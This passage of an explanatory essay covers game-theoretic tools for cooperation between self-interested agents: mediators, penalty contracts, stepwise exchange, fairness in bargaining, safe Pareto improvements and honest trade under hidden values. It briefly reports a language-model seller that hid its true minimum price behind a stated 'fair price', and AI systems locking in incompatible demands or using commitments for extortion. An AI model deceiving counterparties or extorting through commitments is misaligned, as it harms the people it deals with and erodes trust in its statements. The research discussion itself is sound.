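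Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) encountered this problem in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a mediator alongside the agents it served. When they trained the mediator only to maximise total payoffs, agents sometimes refused to delegate to it, in some cases to exploit those that did. The researchers had to add constraints that made delegating worthwhile for each agent.

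For the traders, the mediator could be a courier who collects both parcels and delivers them only if both contain the goods. The traders must trust the courier to follow the announced rule. The courier must also be able to open the parcels, because otherwise a trader could pretend to delegate by handing over an empty box.

### Paying the victim

A contract can achieve something similar while letting the players choose their own moves. Suppose both agree that a player who defects pays *d* to the other. If both defect, the payments cancel.

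| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | *d*, 5 − *d* |
| Agent defects | 5 − *d*, *d* | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator if the payment *d* is more than 2, and to a defector if *d* is more than 1. A payment above 2 therefore makes cooperating best whatever the partner does. At *d* = 2.1, however, a defector still gets 2.9 and its victim only 2.1. At *d* = 3, an agent that cooperates gets 3 even if its partner defects, so the contract raises its security value from 1 to 3. If *d* is more than 3, the agent earns more from being cheated than from mutual cooperation, which gives it a reason to accuse honest partners of defecting.

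With *d* = 3, the agent may still cooperate while its partner defects. This breaks the rule against ever being the sole cooperator, but it does no harm because the contract fully compensates the agent.

Paying for cooperation can have the same effect as penalising defection. If each player pays the other 3 for cooperating, the net payoffs are the same as under the contract above. The two methods can have different effects when the players' payoffs differ. *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate* sorts Prisoner's Dilemmas by whether players can induce cooperation with penalties they set for themselves, with rewards, with both or with neither.

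Payments that are too small may turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. In the version from the discussion of records, with T = 4 and S = −4, a payment of 2 makes cooperating the best reply to a cooperator but not to a defector, so a player should cooperate only if its partner is at least 75% likely to do so. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* tested a similar scheme on people. Its games had unequal payoffs, and every pair of payments that could support cooperation in equilibrium left the players with a coordination problem.

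### Destroying the money instead

In *Preplay Losing Contracts*, Fligler (2026) proposes that a defector should lose money without anyone else receiving it. The loss must exceed both T − R and P − S, so here it must be more than 2. Fligler adds 1 to this threshold by convention, which gives a penalty of 3.

This deters defection just as well but doesn't insure the victim. The table below assumes that the agent defects if its partner refuses to take part. Otherwise it delegates, or signs the contract and cooperates.

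| Partner's behaviour | Mediator | Defector pays 3 to victim | Defector loses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes part and cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Takes part, then defects | Impossible | 3, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Refuses and defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Refuses but cooperates | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |

A partner that signs and then defects hurts itself under either contract, but a careless or malicious partner may defect anyway. Only compensation protects the agent from such partners. Destroying the money works better against groups that plan to defect together, because their members would pay part of any compensation to one another.

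The contract must also take effect only if everybody signs, which makes signing safe. Otherwise, an agent that signed alone would be bound to cooperate and would get 0 against a defector. *CoopEval* cites a result by Jackson and Wilkie that payments players can commit to unilaterally do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### What contracts need

A promise to pay compensation is worth little if the partner can disappear after cheating, so either a court must be able to collect the money or the players must pay deposits beforehand. Someone must also determine who cheated, which is difficult when one trader says the box was empty and the other says it was full.

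In sales of digital goods, a program can sometimes hold the payment and penalize cheating. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018) describes a smart contract, a program that holds and releases money automatically. The buyer and seller each pay a deposit into it. If the seller sends false data, the program confiscates the seller's deposit and refunds the buyer's. If the buyer falsely reports a problem, the buyer loses their deposit and the seller still gets paid. Honest trade is the only equilibrium in which both act rationally at every step. But if the buyer submits a meaningless response, the program confiscates both deposits and the payment, so a spiteful buyer can hurt an honest seller by accepting a loss too.

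Contracts about actions also become long when there are many possible actions and situations. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) therefore uses agreements that only transfer rewards. Suppose each trader agrees to give the other a fixed share of whatever it earns. A trader who earns 5 by cheating a cooperator then keeps 5 minus that share, so a share of 40% is enough to remove the gain. This avoids having to decide who defected, but someone must verify what each trader earned. The earnings must also be transferable, and a trader who wanted a parcel for sentimental reasons can't transfer part of that value.

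### Splitting the exchange into small steps

Traders who can't find a mediator or enforce a contract may still be able to split the goods into small portions and swap them one at a time. If they stop as soon as one cheats, the single exchange becomes a repeated game. Suppose the first swap covers 10% of the goods and each later swap is 90% the size of the one before. The payoffs are then the same as in a repeated game with δ = 0.9. Cooperation is an equilibrium, and an agent that stops after the first empty box is guaranteed a payoff of at least 0.9.

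Traders can do better by choosing the steps carefully. To limit what the agent can lose, the early steps should be small. Later steps can be larger, because gains from completed steps make up for a possible loss. To remove the partner's temptation, no step should be larger than everything still to come, because cheating gains 2 per unit of goods and gives up 2 per unit of the remainder. Both conditions hold in this schedule:

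| Step | Share of the goods | Agent's total if partner cheats here | Partner's total if it cheats here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 9% | 0.99 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 27% | 0.99 | 2.34 |
| 5 | 30% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 15% | 2.25 | 3 |

Each later step covers half of what remains. The agent is guaranteed 0.99 and earns 3 when paired with a copy of itself. Its partner can't gain by cheating until the goods run out.

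The last step is a problem because a trader who cheats there loses no future trades. After ten steps, less than 1% of the goods remains, and cheating on that last piece gains about 0.02. But by backward induction, even that small gain would lead the traders to cheat at every step.

A small deposit can prevent this. In *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026), players in a game of known length place money with a neutral intermediary after each round and get it back at the end unless they have cheated. Over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, payments of 0.03 per round add up to 2.97 before the last round, more than the 2 a player could gain by defecting in that round. Players pay voluntarily because the others treat a missed payment as cheating. The intermediary must commit to the refund rule in advance, but the players don't have to commit to anything. In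 the traders' schedule, a deposit of just over 0.02 would protect the last step, whereas a single exchange would need a deposit of more than 2.

Splitting an exchange works only if part of the goods has a proportionate share of the value and each trader can inspect one piece before sending the next. Splitting it into only two steps gives much weaker protection. An agent's best option is then to put a quarter of the goods in the first step, which guarantees it 0.75, but a partner that cooperates in the first step and cheats in the second earns 4.5.

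Economists have studied this two-step case with real people. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma twice and varied how the fixed total stakes were divided between the two rounds. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, let the players choose the division.

### A different game every time

Two agents may also meet repeatedly without ever playing the same game twice. Damer and Gini, in *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, gave a pair of agents a new, randomly generated game in every round, with 16 actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. Tit-for-tat is useless here, because the partner's last action has no counterpart in the next game. The agents instead estimate each other's attitude, a number between −1 and 1 that says how much weight a player gives to the other's payoff:

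value of an outcome = own payoff + attitude × partner's payoff

A player with an attitude of 0 is selfish, and one with an attitude of 1 maximises the players' combined payoff. The agent keeps 400 guesses about its partner's attitude, what the partner believes about the agent's attitude, and which equilibrium the partner tends to play. After each game, it gives more weight to the guesses that best predicted the partner's action. It then sets its own attitude 0.1 above its estimate of the partner's, keeping it between 0 and 1.

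When two such agents meet, each tries to be slightly kinder than the other, and they soon reach full cooperation. With a selfish partner, the agent's attitude stays near 0.1, so it accepts a loss only if its partner gains at least ten times as much.

The method tolerates gradual change in the partner, but not frequent sudden change. Even when the partner's attitude drifted rapidly, the agent's predictions were as good as picking the right action out of 16 about 55% of the time. But if the partner had more than a 5% chance per game of being replaced by a new random one, the agent couldn't learn anything useful.

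These partners changed at random, but a partner that understood the method could exploit it. Suppose a partner has an attitude of 0.2, the agent adopts 0.3 in response, and the two then play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. The partner's best move is to defect, whatever the agent does. The agent values cooperating with this defector at 0 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and defecting at 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3, so it cooperates. It gets 0 and its partner gets 5.

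## Bargaining over which cooperative outcome to accept

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, equal cooperation is the obvious deal, but many exchanges have no obvious deal. Suppose one trader has flour and the other has honey, and both would gain from swapping a sack of flour for anywhere from one to nine jars of honey. Both may be willing to trade but hold out for different prices. Stastny and colleagues call this a bargaining problem. The players have several equilibria and disagree about which is best. Each equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.

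An agent that concedes gets a deal, but it also gives its partners a reason to ask for more. This happens even when both sides know exactly what each outcome is worth to the other, as they do throughout this section.

### Commitment in Chicken

Chicken, from the first section, is a simple bargaining problem. Each player gets 0.5 if both yield and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, it gets 1 and the other gets 0.25.

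The players could toss a coin to decide who dares, which would give each an average payoff of 0.625. If they choose independently, one equilibrium is for each to dare with probability 2/3. Both then dare 44% of the time, and each gets an average payoff of only 1/3.

As the first section explained, a player can do better by visibly committing to dare, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, because the other's best reply is then to yield. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports that learning algorithms can find this strategy by themselves. When two algorithms each took account of how the other would learn, the one that did so more strongly moved towards always daring, and the other learned to yield.

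Both players may commit at once. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that they are incompatible. They could promise to back down if their demands conflict, but a partner that knew about the promise could exploit it by demanding more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that credible commitments, which help agents cooperate, also make extortion and brinkmanship possible.

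### Sincere and tactical demands

An agent might decide never to yield to bullies. But some partners demand more because they honestly think they deserve it. Suppose two agents can divide 10 units if they agree on a split, and get nothing otherwise. The agent thinks 5 each is fair. Some of its partners sincerely believe that they should get 6, perhaps because they did more of the work, and will refuse anything less. The agent then faces the following argument:

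1. The agent wants to cooperate with sincere partners, so it accepts 4 from them.
2. A partner that would have settled for 5 can make the same demand and look the same in every way the agent can observe.
3. The agent can treat two partners differently only if it observes a difference between them, so it accepts 4 from the tactical partner too.
4. The tactical partner gets 6 this way and would have got 5 by asking for an equal split, so the demand pays.

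An agent that always accepts such demands rewards bullying, but one that never accepts them loses 4 units each time it meets a sincere partner who wants 6. To escape the dilemma, the agent must either tell the two kinds of partner apart, which would make the second premise false, or accept the demand on terms that make it unprofitable, which would change the first premise.

### What the partner's code can reveal

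An agent that can read its partner's code can detect a simple bluff. If the partner's program asks for 6 but would accept 5, the agent can see this and offer 5. But the partner's owner can install a program that refuses anything below 6. The agent can then see the partner's actual standard of fairness, but can't tell from the code that the owner chose it to gain an advantage.

Commenters on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) compare a bargaining partner who won't yield to a boulder. Drivers swerve around a boulder because it won't swerve for them, so an agent may gain by becoming like one. One commenter adds that a company can do this by using customer service staff who have no authority to negotiate.

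The agent could try to find out why its partner is stubborn. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, imagines a robot that rejects any offer below 9 out of 10. If somebody designed it that way, the agent should offer it 9 no more than 55% of the time, so that the designer doesn't gain from it. But a farmer should not reject a harvest as "unfair", since no one set the field's yield to influence farmers. This distinction is sensible, but it requires the agent to know its partner's history, which the partner's code may not record. Some histories are also ambiguous, since people can come to believe sincerely in a standard that happens to favour them.

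A firm policy of refusal deters a partner that reads it before deciding what to demand, but not one that has already committed to a demand, hoping to meet an agent that would give in. Another commenter on the 2024 post points out that each side would like to fix its own policy and have the other adapt.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how this can go wrong when programs read each other's code. Two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both choose the same time:

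| Time | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each person thinks the other has probably submitted a program that asks for its owner's favourite slot but yields to a program that always insists on its own owner's favourite. Each person's best reply is to submit a program that always insists. If both do so, they never meet. The programs could have read each other's code, but each insists regardless of the other's code.

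### Making unfair demands unprofitable

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposed changing the agent's policy so that it accepts unfair terms only if its partner also gets less than it would have from the fair deal. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets a total of 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. An agent that considers 12 each fair should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and its partner 14, or even 11 and 13. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for its partner, because both do better than 8 and the partner gets 1 less than it would have from the fair deal.

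The agent can prepare a list of such deals, each slightly worse for both players than the one before and more tilted towards the partner. If the partner does the same from its own idea of fairness, the two lists should meet in the middle, unless one side's idea is extreme.

When the agent can only accept or refuse, it can use chance instead. If a partner demands 6 of the 10 units and the agent accepts with probability *p*, the partner averages 6*p*. This is less than the fair 5 if *p* is below 5/6. For a partner that demands *x* units, where *x* is more than 5, Yudkowsky's 2016 article suggests accepting with probability

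*p* = (5/*x*)^1.01

The exponent is slightly above 1 so that greedier demands earn the partner slightly less:

| Partner demands | Chance of acceptance | Partner's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | 4.98 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 62% | 4.98 | 1.24 |
| 9 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 |

With a sincere partner that insists on 6, the agent still reaches a deal five times out of six. It never gets less than the 0 it can guarantee itself, and it does not reward bullying. But it fails the "never outscored" standard, since it averages 3.33 to its partner's 4.99. In Chicken, an agent that refuses often enough to deter a bully also falls below its security value (see the first section).

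Refusing more often would also deter tactical demands, but it would waste more of the possible gains. One reader of the 2024 post suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer, so that an offer of 4 out of 10 succeeds 40% of the time. The partner, who keeps 6 if the offer is accepted, would then average only 2.4. *Probabilistic Negotiation* stresses that refusing is not meant as retaliation, since an unfair offer may be an honest mistake.

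People seem to refuse unequal offers more often than is needed to make them unprofitable. In experiments that Yudkowsky cites, people accepted 96% of offers of $5 out of $10, 79% of offers of $4 and 45% of offers of $3, so the person making the offer averaged $4.80, $4.74 and $3.15 respectively. Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted 92% of $4 offers, which earned the person making the offer an average of $5.52, more than an equal split would have. But hard bargaining can still be profitable when many offers are refused. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people mostly offered to trade chips one for one. Software agents that used Bayesian statistics made less acceptable offers, which often failed, but they captured the highest surplus.

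### Where random refusal fails

Random refusal deters only partners that know about it. Suppose some agents accept 3 out of 10 with probability 70%, so a partner that demands 7 from them averages 4.90. Other agents accept 3 with probability 90%, which gives the partner an average of 6.30. If the partner can't tell the two kinds apart and more than one in 14 agents is the second kind, it does better by demanding 7 from everyone than by splitting evenly. Yudkowsky suggests that this may explain why people refuse low offers so often.

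Second offers are a more serious problem. A partner could demand 9 and, if the agent refuses, propose an equal split. If the agent accepts the first demand half the time, the partner averages 7 and the agent 3. The agent can prevent this by making its refusals final. But a partner may have a good reason to return with a better offer, such as learning that its alternatives are worse than it thought. The agent can't always distinguish this from a bargaining tactic, so it must either lose some good deals or leave itself open to exploitation.

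The agent also has to consider its partner's other options. Selling a greedy customer only half as much won't deter them if they can buy the other half from another seller on the same terms.

### When two sincere agents disagree

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal for agents that both protect themselves in this way. Each agent has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which it does not consider itself exploited, even if it is exploiting somebody else. The agents choose an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in both sets. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that the two sets overlap if, roughly, each agent has an acceptable response to anything its partner might do, and that response does not change abruptly when the partner's behaviour changes slightly.

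Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If both always cooperate, each gets 1. If each agent objects only to its partner getting more than it does, both agents accept every outcome in which they cooperate equally often, and the best of these is full cooperation.

Now suppose each agent sincerely thinks that it should cooperate 90% of the time while its partner always cooperates. It would then get 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and its partner 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. To make this its partner's best option, each agent allows the partner 0.1 less for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1:

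partner's payoff ≤ 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − own payoff)

The best outcome in both sets gives the agents the same payoff *u*, where

*u* = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − *u*), so *u* ≈ 0.767

Each agent loses 23% of what it would have earned from full cooperation, even if only one of them wants the better deal and the other insists on equality. An agent that claims 1.1 instead of 1 ends up with 0.767, so it gains nothing by adopting this standard tactically.

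Most of this loss comes from the disagreement itself. Without the penalty of 0.1 per unit, each agent would get exactly what its partner thinks it deserves, which is 0.8. Stuart Armstrong suggested this penalty-free version in response to Yudkowsky's proposal. An agent can't raise its own payoff there by claiming more, because its payoff depends only on its partner's standard. But claiming more doesn't lower its payoff either, so a slightly spiteful partner could cut the agent's share without losing anything. The small penalty prevents this but reduces each agent's payoff by about 0.033.

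### Several reasonable standards

An agent could also limit which demands it takes seriously. Stastny and colleagues require a standard of fairness to be impartial, meaning that its verdict would stay the same if the players swapped places. Suppose one equilibrium gives the players 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11. No impartial standard favours the second, so an agent can dismiss a partner that insists on it.

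But impartial standards can still disagree. In one of the games that Stastny and colleagues studied, two players both want to attend the same concert:

| | Partner chooses Bach | Partner chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 instead of 4, but Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two players' gains, a standard proposed by the mathematician John Nash. In a symmetric game such as Chicken, a coin toss is acceptable under all three standards, so the players have an obvious compromise.

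The researchers trained agents to cooperate according to a particular standard and to punish defection. In a more complex game, where agents collected coins on a grid, some agents mistook a partner's different standard for defection and punished it. The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable standards. An agent that noticed its partner following a different standard picked a new one at random from its own set, and punished only behaviour it still classed as defection. In the concert game, coordination then failed only if the two agents' sets had no standard in common.

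As the first section mentioned, a partner can exploit this flexibility by accepting only its favourite standard. In the concert game, suppose two flexible agents end up at each concert half the time, while a stubborn agent always gets its way with a flexible one:

| | Partner is flexible | Partner insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Agent insists on Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

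This is another game of Chicken. Each player does best by insisting while the other is flexible, but they get nothing if both insist. Flexibility about fairness therefore makes agreement more likely, but it also gives the players an incentive to bargain over who will be flexible.

### Improvements that need no agreement about fairness

In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced a different approach, called a safe Pareto improvement. It is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however the dispute would otherwise have ended. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties that would go to war over territory. The parties could avoid fighting by holding a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war, so the stronger side keeps its advantage.

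An early version of the idea was the surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to burn down a trader's warehouse. The trader could decide to respond to threats against an old shed exactly as it would to threats against the warehouse. The blackmailer then has a reason to threaten the shed instead, if burning it is less trouble. The trader gives in no more often than before, and loses only the shed if it refuses.

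*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tested four ways of building such goals into language models. Fine-tuning the model and leading it through a three-step procedure worked about equally well at making it respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. The model must also not pursue the surrogate goal in other situations, just as the trader should not spend money on guards for the shed.

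A safe improvement may be possible even when players can't agree on a coin toss. In Chicken, a player that expects to dare while its partner yields would rather have its payoff of 1 than the expected 0.625 from a coin toss. A player that doesn't expect this may still claim to in order to get better terms. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by having players bargain with tokens.

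Suppose the payoffs are money. Each player secretly writes "dare" or "yield" on a piece of paper. They have already made a binding agreement that, whatever they write, one of them will actually dare and the other yield, which produces a total of 1.25. They then pay each other so that each gets what the written moves would have earned. Sometimes money is left over:

| Written moves | Players receive | Left over |
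|---|---|---|
| One "dare", one "yield" | 1 and 0.25 | 0 |
| Both "yield" | 0.5 each | 0.25 |
| Both "dare" | 0 each | 1.25 |

If the players simply shared the leftover money, writing "dare" would become less risky and they would do it more often. Instead, they sell the right to this money to an outsider in advance and split the price, which they receive whatever they write. If each player writes "dare" with probability 2/3, as in the equilibrium described earlier, the leftover money is worth an average of

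4/9 × 1.25 + 1/9 × 0.25 ≈ 0.583

A buyer who expects this and pays the full value gives each player an extra 0.292, which raises their average from 1/3 to 0.625, the same as they would have got from the coin toss. The buyer must not be able to influence the players, and the players must not learn the price until they have written their moves, since they might infer from it what the buyer expects them to do.

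The scheme removes the waste when both players dare, but bullying remains profitable, because a partner that always writes "dare" still gets 1 from an agent that always writes "yield".

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested simpler schemes on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. But it also tended to make agreeing on which improvement to adopt harder, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other. An outsider who designs the game may avoid this second round of bargaining. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) develops ways to show that one game will turn out better than another for all its players without predicting which equilibrium they will reach.

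### A guaranteed minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask what players can count on if they haven't agreed on a particular improvement. In their model, players submit programs that read each other's code. Each program has a default, such as always insisting on its owner's favourite meeting time. If the two defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, each program lists the better outcomes it would accept instead, and they play one that appears on both lists. If no outcome appears on both lists, the programs play their defaults.

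Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees both of them at least a minimum payoff. This minimum is a player's payoff in the Pareto-optimal outcome it likes least. In the meeting example, the minimum is 1 each, so two stubborn assistants would settle on slot 3. In Chicken, it is 0.25 each, the payoff for yielding to a partner that dares. A player can safely offer its partner this minimum because the partner could have got as much by giving in completely.

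In Chicken, the minimum equals the security value. An agent could therefore refuse to yield to a bully and still get 0.25, while the bully would get 0.25 instead of 1. This would remove the conflict between security and not rewarding bullies, but only if the bully's program also renegotiates.

The guarantee may also encourage both sides to bargain harder. If a player is certain that its partner will renegotiate, it gets 0.25 against a partner that dares, whether it dares or yields itself. Against a partner that yields, it gets 1 by daring and 0.5 by yielding, so daring is never worse and sometimes better. If both players therefore always dare, each gets 0.25, less than the 1/3 they would have averaged in the equilibrium without renegotiation.

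The proof avoids this by assuming that players are certain their partners won't respond to the offer by bargaining harder. In a 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni treats the problem as unsolved and suggests that partners might take part only if an agent's demands don't depend on whether they take part, or perhaps on whether the agent expects them to. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), DiGiovanni also plans tests of whether language models behave or reason in ways that would rule out safe improvements.

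DiGiovanni and colleagues show that no higher minimum can be guaranteed in general, because players may hold beliefs that leave them with only this minimum. In some games, the minimum is no better than failing to agree. For example, when two agents divide 10 units, each agent's least preferred Pareto-optimal outcome gives it 0 and its partner all 10, and it would also get 0 if they failed to agree.

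## Bargaining when each side's interests are hidden

In the disputes described so far, each side knew what every outcome was worth to the other, which is usually not the case. Suppose Alice has a jar of honey that is worth *s* to her and *b* to Bob. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and each trader knows only their own. If *b* is higher than *s*, any price in between benefits both. But Alice gains if Bob thinks she is reluctant to sell, and Bob gains if Alice thinks he hardly wants the honey.

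Software agents also misrepresent their interests. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, describes a seller that would have accepted $1.29 but presented $1.95 as a "fair price".

### Honest and shaded reports

Suppose Alice and Bob report their values at the same time. If Bob's report is at least as high as Alice's, he buys the honey at the midpoint of the two reports. When *s* = 0.2, *b* = 0.9 and both are honest, the price is 0.55 and each gains 0.35. If Bob reports 0.6 instead, the price falls to 0.4, so he gains 0.5 and Alice gains 0.2. Alice can't detect the lie, because some buyers do value honey at 0.6.

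Now suppose every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each trader. If Alice is honest and Bob reports *r*, he buys whenever her value is below *r*, and his expected gain is

*br* − ¾*r*²

The buyer's expected gain is highest at *r* = 2*b*/3, so his best reply to an honest seller is to report two thirds of his true value. But this loses him some good deals. When *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.7, he reports 0.47 and misses a sale that would have gained the pair 0.2.

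If Alice expects this, she will shade her report too. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, by Chatterjee and Samuelson, analyses this kind of sealed-offer game. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12.

| Reports | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Honest seller, buyer's best reply | 0.037 | 0.111 | 0.148 |
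| Both shade, in equilibrium | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |

An honest seller is secure, since she never sells for less than the honey is worth to her. But a buyer gains by lying to her, and she then loses more than half of her own gain.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A cleverer procedure might make honesty the best policy without losing any good deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none exists under the following conditions:

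1. One seller has a single object, which one buyer may buy for money.
2. Each trader knows their own value and treats the other's as a random draw, independent of their own.
3. Each value can fall anywhere within some interval, and the two intervals overlap.
4. Both traders care only about their average gain, so neither would pay to avoid risk.
5. Either can refuse to take part after learning their own value, and will do so if they expect to lose.
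6. No outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. To prove this for every set of rules, including haggling, it is enough to consider procedures in which both traders report their values honestly. A broker could reproduce any equilibrium by asking both traders for their values and then making the moves they would have made. If a trader could gain by lying to the broker, that trader could also have gained by playing differently in the original procedure, so the original play wouldn't have been an equilibrium.

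The third condition matters because if Alice's value were always below 0.4 and Bob's always above 0.5, a fixed price of 0.45 would make every good deal happen. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the intervals overlap but most values in them never occur. The seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 also makes every good deal happen.

### Why honesty requires giving up some deals

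If values are again equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, a buyer who reports 0.5 would get the honey half the time under a procedure that made every good deal happen. If Bob's value is 0.6, he can report 0.5 and get the same deals on the same terms, but each jar is worth 0.1 more to him than to a buyer whose value really is 0.5. To keep Bob honest, the procedure must give him at least 0.05 more, on average, than it gives that buyer.

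Adding up ever smaller steps of this kind from 0 shows that a buyer with value *b* must gain at least *b*²/2. That averages 1/6 over all buyers, and the same reasoning gives 1/6 for sellers. Together the traders must gain an average of 1/3 to stay honest, but trade creates an average of only 1/6. An outsider would have to pay the other 1/6, which equals the entire average gain from trade.

Without a subsidy, the procedure has to rule out some deals. Suppose it allows a sale only if *b* exceeds *s* by at least some minimum. Each trader now gets fewer deals, so pretending to have a different value is worth less:

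| Minimum gap between values | Average gain from trade | Average gain needed to keep both honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.162 | 0.243 |
| 0.2 | 0.149 | 0.171 |
| 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

Giving up the least valuable deals costs little at first, while the amount needed for honesty falls quickly. The two columns meet at a minimum gap of 1/4, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure does better. Since a gap of *d* has probability density 1 − *d*, the average gain is

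∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64

This is about 84% of the possible 1/6. The traders miss 44% of the sales that would have benefited them, but those are the sales with the smallest gains. The sealed-offer equilibrium in the earlier table reaches this limit, because the buyer's offer meets or exceeds the seller's price exactly when the gap is 1/4 or more.

Other distributions can be worse. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best procedure always captures at least half of the possible gains, and that for some distributions it captures barely more than half. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (Bei, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to markets with many buyers and sellers. It also showed that an outside subsidy of 1% of the possible gains raises the guaranteed share from 50% to at least 56.6%,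 and a subsidy of 10% raises it to about 73.5%.

The theorem also depends on the traders' attitude to risk. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can make every good deal if they are risk-averse enough or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough.

### When proof exposes the person who gives it

The calculation above assumes that Alice and Bob can only make claims. If Bob could prove his value, for example with a signed resale contract, he could not lie about it, but he might regret having the proof.

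Suppose the honey is worth nothing to Alice and she names a price that Bob can only accept or refuse. If she knows only that his value is between 0 and 1, her best price is 0.5, and Bob gains 0.4 if his value is 0.9. Now suppose Bob can prove his value, whatever it is. In one equilibrium he always does, because Alice would take silence to mean that he values the honey highly and would ask for 1. If his value is 0.9, he then pays 0.9 and gains nothing. Every good deal happens, but Alice takes the whole gain. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this more generally and finds that, in some equilibria, a person who holds evidence can be worse off than one who has none.

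Evidence can also reveal more than its owner wants to prove. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. Call them North and South, and let the territory be worth 1. South would win a war with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. North thinks there is only a 20% chance that South's army is strong, so its best offer to South is 0.2. A weak South accepts this, but a strong one fights. On average, North then ends up with 0.3 and South with 0.5, although they could have shared 1 without a war.

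A strong South could let inspectors check its army, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. North would offer 0.5, just enough to prevent a war over the territory, and then attack the weak point. If the attack costs South 0.1, South ends up with 0.4, less than the 0.5 it expects from war, so it prefers to keep the inspectors out and fight. If the inspectors could check the army without seeing the weak point, South would lose nothing by letting them in.

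### Disclosing only to committed partners

South's problem is that it must disclose first and trust North afterwards. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, remove this problem by letting players make both their actions and their disclosures depend on each other's commitments. Each player submits a device, which might be a contract or a computer program, containing roughly these instructions:

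- If everyone else has submitted the agreed device, disclose the private information and carry out the agreed plan.
- If someone has submitted anything else, tell that player nothing and punish them.

North could commit to offering South 0.6 if inspectors find that South's army is strong and 0.2 if they find that it is weak, and to never attacking the weak point. If South is strong, it then gets 0.6 and North gets 0.4, each 0.1 more than they would get from war. Commitments without inspections could not achieve this, because a weak South would claim to be strong.

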